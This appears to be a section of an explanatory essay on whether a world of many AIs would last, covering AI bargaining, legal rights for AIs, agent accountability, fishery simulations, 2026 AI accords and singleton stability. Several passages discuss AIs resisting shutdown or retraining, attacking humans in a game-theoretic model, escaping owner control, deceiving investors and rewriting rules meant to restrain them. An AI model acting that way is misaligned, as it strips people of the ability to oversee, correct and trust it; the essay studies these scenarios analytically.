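Two AIs might not need promises if they built a successor that pursues both their goals. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest that AIs could oversee the construction of a third AI that both trusted to represent their joint interests. The Center on Long-Term Risk similarly imagines AIs bargaining over the document that specifies how a jointly trained successor should behave.

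A natural rule is to weight each goal by its owner's power. If A has 70% of the power and B has 30%, the successor would maximise 0.7 times A's satisfaction plus 0.3 times B's. The resulting split depends on how satisfaction grows with resources. If it grows logarithmically, so that each extra unit adds less satisfaction than the one before, the successor gives A 70 of every 100 units and B 30. If every unit adds the same satisfaction, the successor gives A all 100, because A's satisfaction has more weight. B would then do better to fight, so the AIs would have to agree on a guaranteed minimum or different weights.

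Merging could solve the problem of the rising power. If A and B fixed the weights before B grew stronger, a successor that kept to them would give B no chance to demand more later. But each side would have reason to exaggerate its strength while they were setting the weights, so hidden information could still prevent a merger. (If every power joined, the result would be a single agency, with all the questions that raises about singletons.)

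Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that humans could take part in such deals, because people probably could not design a trustworthy successor themselves or tell an honest proposal from one meant to cheat them.

### Legal rights for AIs

Law is a more familiar way for humans to make deals. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue that AIs should have the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies do, because this would make humans safer. Their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious. It concerns AIs whose goals differ somewhat from ours and who are roughly as capable as humans, so that neither side could be sure of winning a fight.

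Under current law an AI is its owner's property. An owner who finds that an AI has the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI has reason to resist. Salib and Goldstein model the conflict with these payoffs.

| | AIs attack | AIs leave humans alone |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AIs 0 |
| Humans leave AIs alone | Humans 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

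This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000. Threatening AIs with punishment does not help, because they already expect humans to shut them down. A right not to be shut down is also unconvincing, because it disadvantages humans and they may withdraw it when it becomes inconvenient. A contract not to attack does not work either, because if one side broke it, there might be no court left to enforce it.

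A court could, however, enforce a small contract, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing power. In the model, each such trade earns each side 3, and they can keep trading as long as neither attacks. After 1,667 trades, each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by a surprise attack.

The calculation leaves out the chance that trade will end. Salib and Goldstein think that discounting future gains would generally just increase the number of trades needed, but if the discount is large enough, no number of trades is enough. For example, if each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, the expected total can't exceed 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000, which is short of 5,000 however many trades are planned. Their argument works better for an economy with billions of trades, where the chance that any one is the last could be tiny.

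Even with trade, the two sides might still attack out of fear of each other. A side that expects an attack does better by attacking, since it gets 1,000 instead of nothing. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade too. If lasting trade is worth 14,000, that threshold falls to 10%. Contract rights can therefore turn a situation where attacking is always best into one where trading is better for a side that trusts the other enough, but someone still has to build that trust.

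There is some evidence that trade has this effect among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research by Saumitra Jha, who found that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had a long history of trading have less religious conflict today. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who got the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace.

All this requires humans to have something that AIs want. Salib and Goldstein think human work could stay valuable even if AIs became better at everything. An AI with a limited supply of chips might use them all for research and pay people to maintain its servers, even though it could do the maintenance better itself. It would no longer have this reason to hire people if building another robot became cheaper than feeding a person.

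Yudkowsky and Soares think that AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours. They do not expect AIs to see an AI that robbed humans as a threat to other AIs, just as nobody thinks a farmer is a thief for taking eggs from his own hens. AIs that could inspect one another's minds would not need to judge each other by how they treated humans. Yudkowsky and Soares also compare human ownership of a world full of superintelligences to a city where mice legally own most of the property and have the right to make all the big decisions. They would expect people to be running that city before long.

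The two positions mostly concern different periods, so they conflict less than they seem to. Contract rights are most useful while each side can hurt the other and has something to sell. The farmer's hens cannot go to court or fight back. But if humans expected to end up like the hens, they would have the same reason to attack early as the declining power in Fearon's model, and AIs would know this. A court that can enforce a contract for a vaccine cannot guarantee that AIs will still need courts in 20 years.

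### Names, records and someone to sue

AI agents already do things that would have legal consequences if a person did them. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, describes a founder who replaces a start-up's staff with agents. One collects data from websites, another searches patents for ideas, and a third writes sales forecasts for investors. The agents might break a website's terms, copy an invention or mislead the investors. They are not legal persons, and it may be hard to hold the founder responsible for actions she neither ordered nor knew about.

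Records that connect each action to an agent, and each agent to an owner, would make it easier to establish who is responsible. Suppose an agent can gain 100 for its owner by cheating a customer. If there is a 20% chance that someone traces the fraud to the owner, the penalty must exceed 500 to make cheating unprofitable. If good records raise that chance to 80%, the penalty only needs to exceed 125.

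Identity is harder to establish for software than for people. An agent with a bad reputation can start again under a new name, or an owner can run a thousand copies that vouch for one another. Tomašev and colleagues propose linking agents to a registered owner, which would prevent some of this. But it would do little about an agent that had escaped its owner's control, and under current law nobody could sue the agent itself.

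Kolt expects AI agents to use the law, by making contracts and going to court, and also to help write, interpret and enforce it. Disputes between fast agents might need fast judges, which would be another reason to use AI. AIs could then gradually rewrite the rules meant to restrain them.

### Sharing a fishery

Agents that obey every law can still ruin a resource they share. In the fishing version of GovSim, the test by Giorgio Piatti and colleagues, five agents share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. The fish they leave double by the next month, up to that limit, so each agent can take 10 tons a month forever. If each takes 12, they empty the lake in the third month.

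Most models let the resource collapse nearly every time, and even the best saved it only about half the time. Agents did much better when they could talk to each other, and when the experimenters prompted them to consider what would happen if everybody acted as they did.

A newer experiment tested whether better communication could rescue a fishery that had already collapsed. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026), an MIT Media Lab article, describes six AI fishing companies that each tried to maximise their catch over 35 rounds. In one version, they told their neighbours what they had decided and why. In the other, they used the Ripple Effect Protocol, in which each agent also shares how its decision would change if conditions changed. For example, an agent might say it would fish less if the stock showed signs of recovery and others held back too. Software alongside each agent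 combines its neighbours' messages and gives it the result before its next decision.

| | Sharing decisions and reasons | Also sharing how decisions would change |
|---|---|---|
| Fish stock after the crash | 29 | 701 |
| Total catch | 3,454 | 4,480 |
| Total profit | $25,324 | $44,100 |

Both groups overfished at first and drove the stock from about 2,500 to below 200. Without the protocol, most agents eventually cut back, but at different times, so one agent's restraint left more fish for another to take. With the protocol, they cut back together and the stock recovered. Chopra reports stocks and profits instead of survival rates, so the results are hard to compare with GovSim's. He also works on the project that developed the protocol.

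These messages are not binding, and an agent could lie in them. They probably worked because all six companies wanted the fish to recover and mainly needed to act at the same time. In Fearon's model, each side wants a larger share at the other's expense, so a message that a side loses nothing by sending is much less believable.

Chopra also tested the protocol in a supply chain where a retailer, a distributor, a supplier and a factory each see only their own stock and their neighbours' orders. In this game, a 10% rise in customer demand can grow into a 200% jump in production because everyone orders a little extra to be safe. The protocol reduced these swings, and the supply chain cost less to run than it did under ordinary AI agents or teams of business students. A central controller with complete information would have done even better.

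### Agreements between developers and states in late 2026

The companies and governments that control today's AIs have begun to make agreements. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

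Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, under deadlines the White House announced on 3 December (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

A common deadline means no company has to pay for an auditor while its main American competitors do without, which addresses one of the problems with racing. Auditors could also reduce the hidden information that makes rivals suspicious, but only if other companies learn what the auditors find. The companies will have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first they may have different ideas of what an audit should cover. Because all six companies are American, the accord gives them no assurance about what Chinese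 developers are doing.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security is international but commits its signers to less. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signers promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

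Shared alerts could still be useful, because a company that learns of another's accident can look for the same fault in its own models. Sharing alerts also requires much less trust than agreeing to slow down. But neither of the two countries most likely to fear each other's lead is taking part.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Independent inspectors might give Washington and Beijing information that neither would believe from the other. They would find it harder to make either side keep the agreement if it suddenly pulled ahead. At the current rate, AI capability would double three times in the year Guterres proposed for reaching agreement.

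## Would a world of many AIs last?

A multipolar world could end if its members fail to keep the peace and one of them conquers the rest, or if they cooperate so closely that they stop being separate powers. Bostrom expects a singleton eventually, but power could stay divided for decades or centuries first.

Even a small yearly risk of one power taking control adds up. If the risk is 1%, a multipolar world has about an even chance of lasting 69 years and less than a 1% chance of lasting 500. To last for thousands of years, it would need that risk to keep falling. Once one power took control, this "singleton" might be permanent, or it might break up. If each singleton had a 0.1% chance of breaking up each year, and the 1% risk returned after each breakup, the world would spend about 91% of the time under a singleton in the long run.

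### Growing larger than everyone else together

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether a country could gain a decisive strategic advantage through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone. As with AI capability, a small lead in output becomes a large one only if growth keeps speeding up. That could happen once machines can do all mental and physical work, because a country could then turn its output into more workers, who would produce still more output, and larger economies would grow faster. In Davidson's simplest model, a self-contained economy that starts with output *Y*₀ reaches

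*Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*)

after time *t*, where *k* sets the pace. Suppose one country starts with 60% of world output and the rest of the world, trading as one bloc, has 40%. By the time the country's economy has grown tenfold, it has 86% of world output. By the time it has grown a hundredfold, it has 98%.

The leader needs more than half of world output to begin with. The United States has about a quarter, so if it stopped trading, the rest of the world could outgrow it. Davidson thinks an AI lead could plausibly raise its share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

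Cutting off trade would also be expensive, because no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson thinks a leading country might accept a temporary loss, or separate its economy gradually, if growth were fast enough to make up the loss within weeks or months.

Davidson is more worried about copying. A rival can take a robot apart, or train its own AI on the outputs of an AI it rents. American companies would also earn most by directing workers and machines in other countries, so factories in Germany and elsewhere might build most of the new robots. To outgrow everyone else, the United States would have to stop its companies from making profitable sales. Davidson thinks this might happen if a small group seized power there, or if the United States and its allies tried to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their limits on chip exports.

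In a LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one reader replied that leaks and spying would become much rarer once AIs did the research, because no humans would know the secrets. Even a small country might then outgrow the rest of the world, if it started early enough and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. But AI software might stop improving while the leader still had years of factory building ahead, which would give others time to catch up.

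A single company would have a harder task. Davidson imagines a company that acquires $1 trillion of machinery and has nine months before it loses its lead in AI. Its machinery would have to double every month to overtake the roughly $400 trillion of physical capital elsewhere. He expected a doubling to take about a year at first and thought the company would probably fail, but later decided that more advanced AI made its success more plausible.

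### Conquest, or a treaty that nobody can leave

A lasting multipolar world would have to survive many contests like the one modelled in *The Polarity Problem*, because new weapons could repeatedly upset the balance of power. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill suggests that these upsets could stop at *technological maturity*, when society has discovered essentially everything it can. The balance could then last indefinitely if defence had the advantage, but if attack did, the weaker side could no longer hope for a new invention to save it.

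Countries could also bind themselves by treaty. MacAskill describes how two countries could make all their military and police AIs obey a shared agreement. Each would have to verify the other's AIs, which would require a much better understanding of how AIs work internally than anyone has today. Both could gain by avoiding war, and the agreement could bind them indefinitely.

A treaty that its members can leave is not a singleton in Bostrom's sense. But a treaty would be a singleton if every army enforced it, nobody could build another army, and its institutions had the last word on matters such as territory and taxes. This would be true even if the members kept their own governments and none had conquered another. A treaty that only banned conquest would be a borderline case, because it could preserve a world of many powers, but only by placing one authority above them.

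Defenders of gradual growth expect people to notice such a concentration of power and stop it in time. They also think humans will probably hand over control while AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating. This is a good answer to the fear that AIs will suddenly merge, but gradual change can still be hard to reverse. A binding treaty, for example, might be impossible to repeal even if it is easy to see. In Davidson's formula, the country that starts with 60% of world output has only 67% halfway to the date when its growth would become infinite. Most of its gain comes near the end, when the other countries have the least power to object.

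### Why power might stay divided

Weaker powers often unite against the strongest, as European states did against Napoleon. Davidson gives a related reason why a leader's own partners might be cautious. Suppose 100 people have equal shares of the economy, and 51 of them form a bloc that outgrows the other 49. Next, 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresees this may refuse to join the first bloc. But Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop part of its economy from breaking away.

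Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, expects power to stay divided because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware is hard to scale up and rivals are closely matched. These conditions give reason to doubt that one AI will pull far ahead, but they do little to prevent several equal powers from combining.

Large organisations also find agreement harder because they must govern more varied places and people. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* adds that a single centre of power attracts ruthless people who want to control it, and that one accident or attack there could affect everyone. Such people would be less of a danger if an AI ran the centre and chose its own subordinates, but an accident could be just as serious.

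Hanson considers a slower danger in *Will World Government Rot?*. Some systems, such as the Earth's biosphere and industries with many competing firms, keep producing new things, while others decay. Software decays as programmers add features haphazardly, so that its parts come to depend on one another and each further change becomes harder. Reorganising the code helps for a while, but companies eventually replace most large systems. Laws grow more tangled in a similar way, and older firms grow more slowly than young ones. Hanson asks whether a world government would be more like a competitive industry or like one ageing firm.

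He cites a 2023 study by Marten Scheffer and colleagues, which found that a premodern state's risk of ending rose steeply for about its first two centuries and then levelled off. But when a state or a firm decays, others are usually ready to replace it. A world government would have no outside competitors, so it might become steadily less competent and still stay in power.

Error correction would not necessarily prevent this kind of decay. An AI ruler could keep exactly its original goals while the institutions around it became too entangled for it to pursue those goals well. Restoring an old copy of the ruler would not untangle the institutions.

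Governing at a large scale could also become easier. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson writes that a world government of any existing kind probably wouldn't last long. He worries that *futarchy*, his proposal to have voters choose goals and betting markets choose policies, could work well enough to make one last. A world futarchy with the goal of preserving itself might be very good at preventing rivals from arising. AI could also help a world government last if it made large organisations easier to run, as Dai expects.

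### Were past empires singletons?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an essay posted on LessWrong in April 2026, argues that competition gives agents that value intelligence itself an advantage over agents with a fixed, narrow goal. It argues that even a singleton, an agent that controls the world, would face this pressure, because it must still repair itself, control its successors and watch for threats it has never seen. Readers of the essay debated whether history contains small-scale singletons.

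One reader objected that becoming a singleton might not be very hard, since the largest fairly united powers have controlled a growing share of the Earth's resources over time. The reader added that a stable singleton might exist before anyone settles space. The author accepted this possibility and proposed a weaker concept, the "Lonelyton", which has one highest authority in effective control of its domain but need not last forever. The author's examples include Rome, the Mongol khanate, the Aztec Empire and the British Empire, each of which dominated its own smaller world and eventually declined. The British Empire helped produce the Industrial Revolution before it stagnated and broke up.

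These empires are poor tests of whether a singleton would last, because they all had independent powers within reach, which Bostrom's definition rules out. Rome fought Parthia and then Persia, and the rival state of Tlaxcala helped the Spanish defeat the Aztecs. Outside rivals may have caused much of what looks like internal decay.

Tokugawa Japan comes closer to a singleton, because it had very little foreign contact for more than two centuries. Its military rulers, the shoguns, kept the peace for most of that time and fell in 1868, fifteen years after American warships arrived. This is evidence against Tivy's claim that rulers need enemies to hold their factions together, though the shoguns left local lords a good deal of power. The Qin dynasty fits his claim better. It conquered the last of its Chinese rivals in 221 BC, and revolts at home brought it down about fifteen years later. The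 Han dynasty soon reunited China, so the collapse of a ruling power does not always lead to a lasting multipolar world.

### Colonies around other stars

The argument from local agents is strongest in space. The nearest star beyond the Sun is about 4.2 light years away, so a colony there would wait at least eight and a half years for an answer from Earth. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human mind would experience that wait as about 8,500 years. The colony would have to solve unfamiliar problems alone, and the centre could not correct it in time.

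*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models what competition would do to such colonies. In the model, ships land at a star, build up resources there and send out more ships. Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies choose their own strategies, and that nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star, so the first to arrive gets it. After enough generations, the colonists at the frontier will be those whose way of life spreads fastest, whatever the founders wanted.

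Suppose a new colony can build one ship, and its resources double every five years. Ships take 20 years to travel ten light years, and only one in 64 survives. The colony must grow for 30 years before it can launch 64 ships, enough on average to found one new colony. Each hop therefore takes 50 years, and the frontier moves at a fifth of the speed of light. A second group that spent half its resources on other things would have to grow for 35 years before each launch. By the time the first group had travelled 1,000 light years, the second would be about 90 light years behind, and the first would already have claimed the stars ahead of it.

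Hanson found that growth at the frontier would be matched by enormous losses, with only one ship from each star surviving to settle another. A million ships tough enough to penetrate twice as far would be worth as much as a trillion ordinary ones. The few colonists far behind the frontier would be hurrying to catch up, so large regions could remain quiet and full of unused resources. Colonists "burn" the cosmic commons by using what they can to get ahead instead of building something lasting.

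Those who think a singleton could survive in space reply that its colonies would need no orders if each carried a stable copy of the founders' values, as Finnveden and colleagues propose. No colony would then want to outrun the others for its own sake, and together they could count as a single agency in Bostrom's broad sense even if they never communicated.

The length of each journey affects which side's assumption about drift is more realistic. If each journey covers ten light years, crossing our galaxy takes about 10,000 generations of colonies. *Relativistic Colonization* describes a plan by Stuart Armstrong and Sandberg in which one solar system sends a probe directly to every reachable galaxy, and each probe copies itself and sends probes to every star there. This takes only a few generations. *Space races* notes that with so few generations, evolutionary pressure could be much weaker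 than in Hanson's model.

Suppose each new generation has a 0.01% chance of changing its goals. About 63% of lines of descent would have changed at least once after 10,000 generations, compared with only 0.02% after two. In a galaxy with colonies at 100 billion stars, 0.02% is still 20 million colonies, and colonies could also drift during the billions of years after they landed.

What those 20 million colonies could do depends on how easily stars can be defended. Hanson assumes that the first colonists to land keep their star, and he ignores differences in how hard it is to defend. If stars are easy to defend, a colony whose goals drift can keep its own star but cannot take its neighbours', so the original goals still prevail almost everywhere. The loyal colonies could not remove it either, so the singleton would have to tolerate enclaves it did not control. If attack is easier, loyal neighbours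 could defeat a rebel colony, but a rebel that prepared in secret might conquer them first, years before distant colonies heard about it.

Strong defences would also help a multipolar world last. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that if star systems are easy enough to defend, their first owners could keep them indefinitely, unless they traded them or gave them away. If several powers sent out ships, the division of power could become permanent without a treaty. But a star system that is hard to capture might still be easy to destroy, and a colony might change sides without a fight if a rival persuaded it by message.

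Much may therefore be settled before the first ships leave. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, Hanson (2008) argues that how our descendants behave in space depends on how strongly they coordinate during a crucial era. His earlier model suggests they may have time to coordinate, since colonists with the values that competition favours would not leave the solar system until economic growth there slowed. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so Davidson thinks a country with a temporary lead could make it permanent by claiming most of the rest. Light takes only about four hours to travel from the Sun to Neptune, and a power that controlled the solar system could inspect every ship before it left.
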